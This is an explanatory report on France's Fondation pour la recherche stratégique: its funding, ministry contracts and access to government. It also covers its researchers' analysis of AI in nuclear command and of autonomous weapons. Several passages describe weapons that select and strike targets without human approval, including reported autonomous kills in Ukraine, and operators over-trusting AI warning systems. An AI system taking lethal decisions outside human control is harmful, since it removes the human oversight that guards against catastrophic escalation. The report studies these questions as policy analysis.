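# The Fondation pour la recherche stratégique on military AI and strategic stability

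## What the foundation is, who pays for it and how its work reaches government

The Fondation pour la recherche stratégique (FRS) is a French think tank on defence and international security, with offices in Levallois-Perret, on the edge of Paris. It has 32 employees, according to On Think Tanks, a directory of policy institutes. It also works with a wider circle of associates, and its member page on the International Astronautical Federation's site, *Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique*, lists 71 researchers, 26 of them permanent. The same page describes the FRS as the only major independent French think tank devoted entirely to security and defence. Its subjects include missile proliferation, space and the arms industry. Some of its researchers also write about military uses of artificial intelligence, but they do so under their own names, and the foundation itself takes few positions.

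Much of that writing assumes familiarity with the terms of nuclear strategy. Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a nuclear response whose damage would outweigh any gain. The threat is credible only if the state making it has a second-strike capability, meaning it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Strategic stability is a situation in which no nuclear power thinks a rival can disable its deterrent, so none has reason to strike first or enlarge its arsenal. NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications) covers the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. The P5 are the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

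### A foundation with two birthdays

Sources disagree about when the FRS was founded because some confuse two events. Some accounts date it to a merger in 1992–93, others to a decree of February 1993, and library catalogues suggest the end of the decade.

In late 1992 the defence minister, Pierre Joxe, decided to replace an older body, the Fondation pour les études de défense nationale (FEDN). The ministry gave its reasons in a parliamentary reply to Jean-Pierre Chevènement's written question *FEDN*, published in January 1993. The defence ministry provided all of the FEDN's funding. The defence minister named half its board and other ministries named the rest, and its last president had called it a "false foundation". The new body was to have capital that donors gave irrevocably, a president elected by the board, and a board balanced between the founders, government departments and qualified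 outsiders. It was named the Fondation pour les études de défense (FED), and a decree of 26 February 1993 recognised it as a foundation of public utility, a French legal status for bodies that serve the general interest.

In *Mission d'analyse et de proposition relative à l'enseignement et à la recherche*, a report that Prime Minister Lionel Jospin requested in November 1998, François Heisbourg treats the 1998 accounts as the last before the FED merged with CREST, a centre for research on strategy and technology that dated from 1987. Library catalogues fit this timing. The Fondation pour les études de défense's monthly, *Perspectives stratégiques* (1994), stopped with number 43 in December 1998. The record for the Fondation pour la recherche stratégique's *Recherches & documents* (1999), a paper series that CREST had started, shows the new name in use by April 1999. The defence ministry's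 library also lists a volume under the new name, *F.R.S. 1998*, so the name may have been in use a few months earlier. The legal foundation therefore dates from 1993, and the FRS in its present form from 1998–99.

The endowment was meant to make the foundation independent but never did. Heisbourg recounts that companies, mostly arms manufacturers, were "invited" (his quotation marks) to contribute several million francs each, about 25 million in total, so that the foundation could live largely on the income. By 1999 its financing plan consisted solely of 7.7 million francs from the defence ministry. Fifteen of its 45 staff were on loan from the ministry, eight of them conscripts. Heisbourg attributed this to private firms' unwillingness to give enough for defence studies alone, more than to poor performance. He proposed moving research capacity from the FRS into the IHEDN, the state institute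 that teaches defence to officers, officials and civilians. The foundation survived, and Heisbourg later ran it until 2005.

### Money and management

The Fondation pour la recherche stratégique still has its original capital, but the sum is still too small to fund its work. The statutory fund stood at €3.96 million in the 2024 accounts, close to the euro equivalent of 25 million francs. A 3 per cent return on it would bring in about €120,000 a year. The foundation ran a deficit of €220,185 in 2024, after losing €22,156 in 2023.

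Subsidies fill much of the gap. The Armed Forces ministry gave €1,225,000 in 2024, the Prime Minister's services €233,100, the Foreign Ministry €70,000 and the Interior Ministry €60,000. The remaining subsidies came from East Asia: €150,000 from Taipei's representative office, €63,520 from the Korea Foundation and €35,556 from Japan's foreign ministry. French state bodies supplied about 86 per cent of the subsidies, and the Armed Forces ministry alone supplied two thirds.

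The FRS earns money from contracts on top of its subsidy. The Cour des comptes, France's public audit office, examined the ministry's forecasting work for 2017–2024. The summary in Theatrum Belli's *Fonction anticipation stratégique et prospective des Armées* puts the FRS budget at €4 million, half of it from the ministry. Subtracting the €1.2 million subsidy from that half suggests that ministry contracts are worth roughly €800,000 a year, or a fifth of the budget, though the two figures may not refer to the same year. The only available breakdown for industry and the European Union is an unsourced one for 2016, which attributes 9 per cent of resources to private firms and 14 per cent to the EU and international organisations together.

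Under the original design that Heisbourg describes, the state holds a minority of seats on the board. Bruno Racine has chaired the board. Xavier Pasco, a specialist in space policy, became director in October 2016, and On Think Tanks still listed him as head in 2025. His predecessor, Camille Grand, ran the foundation from 2008 until he left to become NATO's assistant secretary general for defence investment. Bruno Tertrais, the foundation's best-known writer on nuclear weapons, was a senior research fellow in 2015 and deputy director by 2020.

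### From tender to report

The current contract for the Observatoire de la dissuasion, a programme on nuclear deterrence, shows how the ministry buys this research. The ministry uses "observatoire" to mean a standing research programme that delivers regular notes or bulletins on one subject. Its purchasing office opened the competition in December 2025 with a notice in the official bulletin of public contracts, BOAMP's *Observatoire 2026-03 "Observatoire de la dissuasion"* (2025), which estimated the value at €250,000 before tax. The office received two bids, scored them 70 per cent on quality and 30 per cent on price, and chose the FRS on 3 April 2026. It signed the contract on 4 May at a price of €249,345, according to BOAMP's *Avis d'attribution de marché* (2026). That price covers one year and two automatic renewals, so the ministry pays around €83,000 a year.

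The FRS also won a larger contract, worth €606,855 over three years, for a programme on multilateralism in the Indo-Pacific, again against one rival (second *Avis d'attribution de marché*, BOAMP, 2026). It was the only bidder for a €38,680 study of how France should respond to American and Chinese efforts at economic self-sufficiency (BOAMP award notice, 2026). BOAMP (2026) lists another study at €37,820. The four awards total about €930,000, most of it spread over three years. A budget report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, lists framework contracts and "consultances" alongside these one-off studies and the observatoires. The ministry can award consultances directly, without a tender.

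Only some of the foundation's work is published. The deterrence programme publishes a bulletin on the foundation's website, but other work goes only to the client or can be traced only through a catalogue. Heisbourg's *La fonction de transfert "France"* (2002) is a 32-leaf consultancy report assessing French influence abroad. The ministry's library holds it under its contract number, with the reference of the March 2002 letter that notified the order. None of the three complete award notices from 2026 mentions publication, and no public list matches contracts to papers, so the share of the foundation's writing that appears on its website is unknown.

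The foundation publishes mainly in two series. Longer studies appear in *Recherches & Documents*, which it inherited from CREST. Shorter papers appear as Notes de la FRS, published online in French and English since 2005, according to a German library's record of the Fondation pour la recherche stratégique's *Note* (2005). A paper in either series may grow out of a contract, so readers can't tell from publication alone who first asked the question.

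### The neighbours

Three other institutes compete with the FRS for attention, and to some extent for money. Ifri, the French institute of international relations, says it relies largely on private donors, and it has over 90 partner companies and organisations as of 2026. When Heisbourg compared them, IRIS, the institute for international and strategic relations, covered similar ground but appeared more in the media. IRSEM belongs to the Armed Forces ministry, which set it up in 2009 by merging four of its own research centres (Jeangène Vilmer, *La relève stratégique*, 2020).

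| | Legal status | Budget | Main source of money | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRS | Public-utility foundation | €4 million | Armed Forces ministry, about half | Defence and security |
| Ifri | Public-utility foundation | €8 million | Mostly private | International relations in general |
| IRIS | Association | €5 million | 80 per cent public in 1998 | International relations, strategic affairs |
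| IRSEM | Part of the ministry | Within the ministry's budget | Armed Forces ministry | Defence research |

The FRS and Ifri have the same legal form, so it explains little of the difference in their funding. Ifri's wider range of subjects probably explains more, because a bank or an energy company has reasons to pay for analysis of the Middle East or trade policy but few to pay for a paper on missile proliferation. In 1998, by Heisbourg's figures, public money made up about 80 per cent of the budgets of both IRIS and the two bodies that became the FRS, against 52 per cent at Ifri. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London took less than 2 per cent of its income from governments, because it refused state operating grants and study contracts on principle and could draw on charitable foundations of a kind that France barely has.

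IRSEM belongs to the ministry, but its researchers can still have formal freedom to disagree with it. Its papers, such as Alexis's *Les entités éligibles au Fonds européen de défense*, carry a notice that they bind only their authors and are in no way the ministry's official position. IRSEM researchers can also have a secure institution behind them, whereas those at the FRS are legally independent but have a contract to renew.

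### The European consortium

The foundation's most formal link with Brussels is the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, which the Council of the European Union created in 2010 to give EU diplomacy a network of independent institutes. The FRS was one of four founding members, with the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, the IISS and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Institutes in Rome and Vienna joined later. The consortium publishes papers, runs a course, and holds conferences and closed meetings where researchers meet EU officials. Its page on the FRS (nonproliferation.eu, *Foundation for Strategic Research*) lists proliferation crises, ballistic missiles, deterrence and disarmament among the foundation's subjects. The page also profiles researchers, including Nicolas Mazzucchi, who covered cyber and energy and had led an energy analysis team at the French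 joint staff before joining the FRS.

### Access, and what it changes

People who call the FRS influential cite evidence such as the careers of Mazzucchi and Grand, and there is plenty more. Tertrais spoke at a colloquium on fifty years of French deterrence, where the programme also included the commanders of the French nuclear air and submarine forces and a closing address by the defence minister (proceedings published by IRSEM, 2015). The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 38* (2020) records the defence committee hearing him alongside an Ifri researcher. According to a report by the Assemblée nationale, the committee heard another FRS researcher, Emmanuelle Maitre, in 2023, in a closed session on the ethics of deterrence with a bishop and the spokesman of the anti-nuclear campaign ICAN France. It invited her back in April 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 43*, 2026).

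All of this gives the FRS access to government. It would have influence, in a narrower sense, if a sentence in a doctrine, a budget line or a negotiating position would have been different without one of its papers. Heisbourg's example of such influence is the American institute RAND, whose studies of NATO enlargement fed into later political and budgetary decisions. He thought this was rare in France, and complained that governments there tended to bring analysts in after a decision, to relay it or to soften their criticism. The 2020 hearing partly fits that pattern, since the committee's chair asked the two experts to interpret a major speech on deterrence that the president had given a few days earlier.

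The audit office's findings are consistent with this, though they cover everything the ministry receives or produces in this field, and FRS work is a small part of that. The office found that some intelligence notes have eager readers, while others, especially monitoring notes, get no response.

No such change has come to light on defence AI, in either French or EU policy. The FRS has produced relevant work, including a 2019 study on AI and the army, but a military readership is another example of access rather than evidence of a policy change. An effect on diplomacy may be easier to find in the peer-review exercises under the Biological Weapons Convention, though these have little to do with AI. Ministries seldom credit think tanks in their policy documents, and a confidential report can persuade an official without being cited. The claim that the FRS shapes French military AI policy is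 therefore unproven, but it has not been shown to be false.

### Does the money narrow the conclusions?

Before he took charge of the foundation, Heisbourg wrote that institutes that live on state money are tempted to avoid making trouble for the state or contradicting it, because that is what it seems to want. His main example was 1989, when French institutes as a group were not eager to explain that East Germany might not last another ten years. He also observed that a researcher with a civil servant's job for life risks less by dissenting than the director of a nominally independent institute who needs next year's subsidy to pay the staff. By that reasoning, the FRS is more exposed to pressure from the state than a state research centre would be.

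One would expect the pressure to be greatest on deterrence, because the ministry that runs the nuclear forces also pays for the observatoire that studies them. The Cour des comptes also lists doctrines treated as immutable among the limits on the ministry's own thinking about the future. This is a reason to read FRS work on deterrence closely, but it does not show that any particular paper was slanted to suit the ministry. A researcher may defend French doctrine because he finds it convincing.

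A second criticism is political. In a 2017 *Le Figaro* article about the Atlanticist turn in French diplomacy, the essayist Hadrien Desuin described the foundation as neoconservative. The label is hard to test against an institute whose researchers publish individually, and it has little to do with arms control or software. The East Asian subsidies are a more concrete matter. Taiwan's office in Paris now gives the foundation more than the French foreign ministry does, which is relevant to readers of its work on China. FRS researchers can also face pressure from outside France. In 2019 the Chinese company Huawei sued one of them, Valérie Niquet, for defamation after she spoke on television about the company's links to the Chinese state.

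Heisbourg saw no realistic substitute for state money, because cutting the grants would end the research and turning to corporate consulting would take it out of public debate. He wanted the state to pay more steadily and to tolerate irreverence. A quarter of a century later, the audit office is making a similar request for longer-lasting funding, which might not be tied to specific projects. The ministry tends to do the opposite. Its strategy directorate, the DGRIS, supports more than thirty publications, conferences and other projects a year, and its *Guide de la campagne de subvention 2026* puts the directorate's strategic priorities first in the selection process. According to the Sénat, the 2026 budget cuts funding for strategic research while raising new commitments for the programme that contains it by 27 per cent.

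The ministry also depends on the FRS. When a study attracts one bid and a three-year programme attracts two, the ministry has few alternatives, which gives the FRS more freedom to disagree than its accounts alone would suggest. How much its researchers use that freedom has to be judged from their arguments.

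## How its researchers think AI affects nuclear deterrence

The Observatoire de la dissuasion, the FRS's ministry-funded programme on deterrence, published its bulletin almost monthly from March 2019 (number 63) to January 2021 (number 83). The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium lists 2020 issues about the French army chief's "strategic vision" and Chinese views of strategic conventional strikes. Kempf (2018) recommended the Observatoire and Ifri's own programme in an Ifri article.

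Benjamin Hautecouverture, an FRS researcher, wrote an article about AI and strategic stability in September 2019. Héloïse Fayet, who coordinates research on deterrence and proliferation at Ifri, counts him among the most prolific French-language writers on the subject. In *French thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), she quotes five passages from his article and paraphrases others. Readers can use her endnotes to separate most of his arguments from hers.

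### Hautecouverture's test

Hautecouverture distinguishes two disputes. The first is about whether AI is destabilising the balance between nuclear powers, or soon will, and therefore whether it is too early to plan for the dangers. The second is about whether AI is a risk to that balance or an opportunity to strengthen it. He notes that the literature describes more risks than opportunities.

He then proposes a narrower test of whether an application of AI encourages anyone to use nuclear weapons first, or to enlarge or diversify an arsenal. The test is based on the strict sense of strategic stability, and it is useful because it sorts applications by their effect. Software that schedules submarine repairs may be harmless even though it serves the nuclear force, and a conventional system that finds missile launchers may be harmful. The test is harder to apply after the fact, since governments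 usually have several reasons for enlarging an arsenal.

### Doubt about retaliation

A government that doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear attack will want to detect the attack sooner and decide faster, and machines can help with both. Fayet credits Hautecouverture with arguing that states have built ever more sophisticated detection, warning and command systems because they need a credible second strike. This is the least securely documented of his points, because she names him but gives no page. The next step in the argument, which may be Fayet's own, is that a state with little faith in its second strike might adopt launch on warning, firing before the incoming weapons land, and might do so on the basis of an AI system's assessment.

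AI could also create the doubt. Fayet quotes a 2018 interview in which Corentin Brustlein, then head of security studies at Ifri, said that AI-aided intelligence could make mobile launchers and submarines easier to find. He argued that nuclear powers that feared for their arsenals might then use them sooner.

This example uses invented numbers to show how much depends on tracking. A state has 20 mobile launchers, and its rival has a 50 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. AI then raises that chance to 95 per cent.

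| Share of launchers found | Share of found launchers destroyed | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 10 | About 1 in a million |
| 95% | 100% | 1 | 36% |
| 50% | 80% | 12 | About 1 in 90 million |
| 95% | 80% | 4.8 | 0.4% |

If the rival destroys every launcher it finds, better tracking cuts the average number of survivors from ten to one. The owner would need 200 launchers to expect ten survivors again, or it could plan to fire before the attack arrived. A larger arsenal and earlier use are the two outcomes in Hautecouverture's test.

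In the last row, a fifth of the launchers that the rival finds still escape, perhaps because they move before the missile lands, and the chance of losing all 20 falls from 36 per cent to less than 0.5 per cent. Good tracking therefore disarms a state only if the rival's weapons also destroy nearly every launcher it finds. But the launchers' owner can't be sure how good the rival's tracking or weapons are, and may prepare for the worst.

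### Trust, caution and ignorance

The other mechanisms are more clearly Hautecouverture's, because Fayet quotes him directly and gives the pages. One is that commanders may trust an algorithm too much because it has succeeded so often, which he thought was a greater risk than the removal of human responsibility. This seems especially likely with warning systems. Operators will come to trust a system that correctly reports for years that nobody is attacking, even though that record is little evidence of how it would handle a strange signal in a crisis. The European Leadership Network (2025), a group of former and serving officials that commissioned Fayet's review, lists opacity, unreliability and exposure to cyberattack among the dangers of AI in NC3. Opacity makes over-trust worse, because an operator who can't follow the system's reasoning can judge it only by its record.

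Hautecouverture also saw benefits. Fayet cites his arguments that automated warning could give leaders more time, that automation adds backup ways to pass on launch orders, and that people and machines together could make command systems safer. Extra time would be valuable because, she writes, the military has a few minutes at best to assess an intercontinental missile launch and put options to political leaders. But leaders might not keep the time they gained if their rivals were also speeding up. Fayet concludes that the faster pace of operations, more than AI itself, is seen as the source of instability.

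Hautecouverture expected the established nuclear powers to move slowly. He argued that they have been very conservative about new technology because they don't want to create vulnerabilities or make their weapons less reliable. Bruno Tertrais gives other reasons for slow change in an essay on French deterrence after the Cold War, which the ministry's research institute reprinted in *Articles et documents sur la dissuasion nucléaire* (2025). He blames resistance to change in a field so close to national sovereignty, and the weight of equipment programmes. If he is right, some of the caution is inertia, and it may not last once a new programme includes AI from the start. Hautecouverture's argument also fits the Soviet Union poorly. In the 1980s Soviet leaders evidently worried more about being able to retaliate than about the risks of new technology, and they built Perimeter, a partly automated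 system for passing on launch orders if an attack had killed them.

He was less sure about India, Pakistan and North Korea, and asked what safety culture they had. The passage Fayet quotes offers no evidence that theirs is weaker. India and Pakistan have since endorsed human control over nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. Such declarations are poor evidence of safe practice, whether they come from these two countries or from the older nuclear powers.

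The last mechanism Hautecouverture described, which has held up best, is the risk created by nuclear powers' ignorance of each other's technical progress. He argued that AI would improve stability only if states coordinated to stop one side's advance from provoking the other. In the launcher example, the owner doesn't know whether its rival can find half its force or nearly all of it. Six years later, Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, still found both the United States and China opaque about AI's role in their nuclear command. A rival could even exploit the uncertainty. General Pierre Réal, whom Fayet also quotes, warned that a state might advertise the AI in its nuclear forces so aggressively that France would hold back for fear of setting off an unstable system.

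### Why French officials worry less

French officials have maintained that little of this threatens their own deterrent. France relies on submarines and aircraft, and threatens unacceptable damage to the centres of power of any state that attacks its vital interests. It rejects fighting a nuclear battle but reserves the right to give an aggressor a single nuclear warning. As of 2023, as Fayet notes, it had no early-warning system of its own and no missile defence covering its territory, so there was no automated alarm that a president might trust too much. Emmanuel Chiva, then head of defence procurement, told deputies in January 2023 that rivals were already using better data processing for early warning, but that this did not undermine the foundations of French deterrence.

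Fayet describes France's posture as limited to a second strike and a nuclear warning strike. This slightly understates the posture, because France could carry out the warning strike before anyone else had used a nuclear weapon. Hautecouverture observed that people alarmed by AI were calling for every nuclear power to promise never to strike first, a promise France has not made.

Tertrais has written more about the president than about technology. He co-wrote *Le Président et la bombe* (2016) and published a book on French doctrine, forces and prospects in 2017. At a 2024 conference, he argued that France is the only nuclear state whose nuclear decision-maker is elected by direct universal suffrage, and that the deterrent's legitimacy and credibility rest on this, according to the proceedings, *La dissuasion nucléaire française depuis De Gaulle* (2025), published by the French atomic energy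 commission and the Fondation Charles de Gaulle. Russia also formally elects its president directly, so France is unique only if Russian elections are discounted. If credibility does depend on voters choosing the person who decides, handing the decision to a machine would weaken French deterrence even if the machine never made a mistake.

### The 2026 speech and the European role

The official argument became harder to sustain on 2 March 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron gave a speech on deterrence at Île Longue, the base for France's missile submarines. Emmanuelle Maitre of the FRS explained the speech to deputies at an Assemblée nationale hearing on 1 April. Macron announced a larger arsenal, after more than three decades of cuts or stability, and a policy of "advanced deterrence" with eight European partners. The partners are to join French nuclear exercises more often and may temporarily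 host parts of the French nuclear forces. Macron also said they can support the deterrent through early warning, air and missile defence, and long-range conventional strike. If early warning comes to inform French nuclear decisions, Hautecouverture's concern about over-trust will apply to France too.

Maitre contrasted this arrangement with the American one, which depends on a nuclear power's will to keep its promise to protect its allies. In the French arrangement, each side's contribution is meant to make the other's more credible. For example, partner aircraft could make a French nuclear raid more robust, though France must still be able to carry it out alone. A deputy asked whether such cooperation might blur who was in charge. Maitre replied that no foreign leader thinks the United States needs German or Belgian consent to launch a nuclear strike just because it holds joint NATO exercises.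 Maitre was addressing who makes the decision, not how far a president might depend on other countries' sensors and software for the information used to make it.

Maitre gave three possible reasons for enlarging the arsenal: deterring more than one adversary at once, getting past future missile defences, and sending a political signal. AI was not among them, so France has met one half of Hautecouverture's test without AI being an obvious cause. AI could still contribute by improving missile defences. Maitre said there is high confidence today that advanced weapons can get through, but thought it unwise to rule out a technological breakthrough. Fayet, citing a 2019 article by Stéphane Delory in the Observatoire's bulletin, says American progress in AI could improve the command of missile defences and also help with pre-emptive strikes. The two uses reinforce each other because a first strike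 could leave few enough missiles for the defences to stop.

Hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight, are one response to such defences. France is developing one, the ASN4G, for its aircraft, and Maitre mentioned it as a possible part of the expansion. She was less enthusiastic about missile defence for French territory. She said it can't replace nuclear deterrence and complete protection is an illusion, although protecting certain sites would fit French doctrine. Germany sees the matter differently, and she expected compromises.

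Maitre's testimony to deputies was mostly sympathetic to the government, but she had reservations. She said that more warheads do not automatically bring a major strategic gain, and that France's position on disarmament does not strictly breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) but does not fully match its spirit. *La dissuasion nucléaire française* (2026), in the ministry's magazine, presents the speech as a step towards "strategic clarity", but Maitre pointed out that France will stop publishing the number of its warheads and will stay deliberately vague about its vital interests.

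### Human control and the P5 talks

France has made one explicit promise about AI and nuclear weapons, jointly with Britain and the United States. In a working paper of 29 July 2022 for that year's NPT review conference, the three governments undertook to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use (cited in Chernavskikh and Palayer, *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, 2025). The word "informing" extends the promise to the warning and intelligence a leader relies on. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's agreement of November 2024 was narrower, affirming human control over the decision itself.

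Even the broader wording doesn't prevent over-trust, because an officer who approves every assessment a machine produces is still involved. All P5 states have now endorsed human control in some form, but the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or limits, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* also reports a lack of agreement on what human control means.

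The obvious place to work this out is the P5 process, in which the five governments discuss doctrine and risk reduction. Risk reduction means lowering the chance of war by accident or misunderstanding, without necessarily cutting arsenals. Fayet proposed a P5 statement on keeping humans in the loop, combined with stronger crisis communications. Hautecouverture also called for coordination, though he wrote before the war in Ukraine. By 2024 Maitre was describing the collapse of the arms control system left from the Cold War and the decay of the norms that supported it. In April 2026 she still saw value in political promises about AI. She told deputies that these promises can't be verified but express a strong commitment to a norm, and that the American-Chinese statement was notable because China usually resists any form of arms control.

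The NPT review conference that ended on 22 May 2026 made no visible progress on this and was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Diplomats told Arms Control Today, for *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, that the United States had insisted on language faulting Iran, which Iran refused to accept. Before the conference, Maitre had told deputies that the French build-up would anger many states without nuclear weapons but would look relatively minor beside other crises, including the strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. The dispute over Iran supports her assessment, though Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the P5's reluctance to talk seriously about disarmament.

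Pressure on the nuclear powers now comes mainly from states outside the P5. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control (Lederer 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*). All nine nuclear-armed states, including France, boycotted the conference.

### Fayet's criticism and Maitre's answer

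Fayet thinks French experts have mostly avoided the subject. None of the official documents she reviewed dealt directly with AI in NC3, and only a few of the think-tank and academic papers did. She found no French equivalent of the books that English-speaking scholars have written on AI and nuclear strategy. She attributes this to a small research community, a belief that the technology is too immature, and a conservative debate in which talk of AI seems to spoil the "purity" of deterrence. Put bluntly, she writes, people either regard AI in NC3 as so dangerous that they mustn't discuss it, or assume it will never happen and so needs no discussion.

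She says that Hautecouverture's analysis reflects this attitude. That seems unfair, because he discussed how automation could go wrong as well as why states might want it. Her complaint is stronger if it concerns France's own arrangements, since none of the passages she quotes from him examines the French command system. Secrecy would explain that omission as easily as deference to the ministry. The omission is also not unique to the FRS. Fayet reports that a French disarmament group made the same complaint about an Ifri study of military AI.

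De Neve (2025) has since published a longer French-language study in Belgium, which examines AI in nuclear command and traces the debate back to the Cold War. At the FRS, the closest thing to a reply is Maitre's answer in April 2026 to a deputy who asked whether AI strengthens deterrence or makes it less stable, and who asked about China in particular. She did not say which, and on China she mentioned only the statement with the United States. She said most research on AI and nuclear weapons concentrates on the decision to launch, although few governments seriously consider giving up human control of it. She thought the more concrete and immediate issues might lie in the many technical ways AI already affects nuclear operations.

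Fayet had mentioned several examples, though Maitre gave none. Underwater drones could clear the channel that French missile submarines use to leave Brest, and uncrewed aircraft could accompany nuclear bombers. The simulation programme that France uses to certify its warheads without test explosions probably also relies on AI tools. A president could keep sole control of the launch decision even as these technologies changed how the nuclear forces work.

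## What its researchers say about autonomy and AI on the battlefield

FRS researchers have written in more detail about AI in the army than about AI in the nuclear forces. Their main work on AI in the army is *Impacts de l'intelligence artificielle dans le champ de bataille* (Mazzucchi, Lassalle and Jay Mourtont, 2019), a study that the foundation and the firm Eurocrise produced for the army in January 2019. The study forecasts how AI would change land warfare by 2035. Almost half of that period has passed, so several of its judgements can now be checked.

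The researchers assumed that military AI would stay narrow. They defined limited AI as AI that does one task well, and compared it to a "cyber-prosthesis" that helps people without replacing them in complex work. General AI, which they put about 80 to 120 years away, would combine many kinds of sensor data, handle many tasks and act with wide autonomy.

That estimate is out of date. It was also a pessimistic reading of its source, a 2017 survey of machine-learning researchers led by Katja Grace. The combined responses gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task within 45 years, and the figure of about 120 years was for automating every job. General-purpose models now write software, interpret images and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Thierry (2026), in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*, lists drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and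 controlling a robotic unit among the French forces' uses for Mistral's AI. The army's strategic studies centre still described AI as far from human intelligence in *Démythifier l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2025). Even if that is right, there is little reason now to plan on an 80-year wait.

### Three degrees of human control

Mazzucchi and colleagues sorted military systems by how much a machine may do without a person, using terms from a 2017 Pentagon roadmap.

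- **Human in the loop:** The machine identifies and tracks targets and proposes responses, but nothing important happens until a person acts. Their example was Aegis, the US Navy's missile defence system, as crews normally run it.
- **Human on the loop:** The machine handles routine work and pinpoints targets while a person supervises, and a person must still approve lethal action. They chose the Harop, an Israeli drone that attacks radars by crashing into them. An operator can guide it, or it can home in on radar signals by itself.
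- **Human out of the loop:** Once someone has switched it on, the machine makes every decision, including whether to fire. The authors wrote that no armed force had such a system in service, because that would let a machine decide who lives and dies.

Their own examples undermine that last claim. A Harop in automatic mode attacks whichever radar it finds transmitting in its area, and nobody has to approve the target. According to a footnote, Aegis also has a fully autonomous mode, though crews never use it in operations. The claim holds only if one classifies weapons by how people usually use them rather than by what they can do.

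The scale also has no obvious place for a weapon that will fire unless its supervisor stops it. "On the loop" commonly describes such a weapon, but Mazzucchi and colleagues required approval first. The French navy has since used a looser category, "man over the loop", in its *Stratégie d'Intelligence Artificielle pour la Guerre Navale* (2025), where a person supervises machines that are accurate and autonomous enough to keep working independently. The phrase covers automation in general, so it doesn't by itself allow a weapon to fire alone.

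Events in Ukraine have since crossed the line the authors thought armies would respect. De Roucy-Rochegonde (2026), in *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?*, cites a Ukrainian drone manufacturer who said in June 2026 that fully autonomous systems had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier, during a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The test shows that someone was willing to let a machine make the decision, though not that such systems were in regular service. She also reports President Zelensky's announcement in April 2026 that robots and drones had captured a Russian position with no soldiers present. This is weaker evidence of autonomy, because people may have been steering the machines. Many drones in Ukraine still had remote pilots or supervisors when Ifri published *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain*.

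### The French position on autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack, though governments dispute the definition. Mazzucchi and colleagues wanted the army to decide, mission by mission, how much autonomy the laws of war permit, and did not propose a ban. Robots could clear bombs or decontaminate ground on their own to spare soldiers' lives. Lethal autonomy was harder to justify for an army that fights among civilians, since a machine may not be able to tell them from combatants. The researchers thought automation was easier to accept under the sea, where there are few civilians.

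They wrote that doctrine should set how much autonomy an armed robot has in the hardest case, when it has lost contact with its operators, but they did not suggest a limit.

Two years later, the defence ministry's ethics committee made a firmer distinction in *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021). It said that fully autonomous lethal weapons differ in kind from weapons with some autonomy because of who makes the critical decisions. France rejects fully autonomous weapons and allows partly autonomous ones under strict conditions, according to *Cadre juridique éthique et normatif*, a student report from the École de guerre économique (EGE) in Paris. This distinction lets France oppose "killer robots" while developing weapons with a good deal of automation, but it depends heavily on what counts as effective human control.

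French diplomacy has moved further than the doctrine. During the Assemblée nationale's 2017–22 term, the government said in a written answer that immediately opening negotiations on a ban treaty would not be the right response. By 2024 France was helping to negotiate a UN resolution on the subject, proposed by Austria and others, and it voted in favour, according to a later answer to the Assemblée. Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty that restricts particular arms, have clarified the disagreements but have not led to negotiations on binding rules. The mandate of the expert group holding the talks expires in 2026. A report by the Assemblée nationale therefore backs a resolution asking France and the EU to support binding prohibitions and "meaningful" human control over lethal force.

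### Scoring AI against eight factors

Most of the 2019 study covers less dramatic uses. Mazzucchi and colleagues took the army's eight "factors of operational superiority", the qualities its planners think give a force the advantage. For each, they looked for plausible uses of AI, often drawing on American or Israeli projects, and gave a score of one to three plus signs. They also asked whether the use was specific to the army or common to all the armed forces.

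| Factor | Main uses of AI | Score | Specific to the army? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Sorting intelligence before an analyst works on it | +++ | Partly |
| Cooperation | Protecting and reconfiguring communications networks | ++ | No |
| Agility | Simulating enemy behaviour, faster planning | + | No |
| Mass | Drone swarms and robots alongside soldiers | ++ | Yes |
| Endurance | Predicting breakdowns, driverless supply convoys | ++ | Yes |
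| Morale | Monitoring soldiers' mental state | + | No |
| Influence | Tailoring messages, identifying local leaders | ++ | Partly |
| Command | Helping commanders decide | + | No |

The authors assigned the scores by judgement, without a formula, so the difference between one plus sign and two doesn't mean much. The reasoning in each entry is more useful. On mass, they imagined cheap drones scouting ahead of an infantry squad, relaying its radio signals, overwhelming enemy sensors and taking losses in place of soldiers. On endurance, they wanted sensors to warn that a particular vehicle was about to fail, so that mechanics could replace a part before it broke instead of overhauling a whole fleet. They also recorded failures, such as a robot mule that the US Marines rejected because it was too noisy.

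Two of the higher scores look right. Drones have become mass equipment like munitions, according to a Sénat report from the 2025–26 session, and armies use ground robots mainly for logistics. AI-coordinated swarms from the Ukrainian company Swarmer have been at the front since spring 2024, according to de Roucy-Rochegonde.

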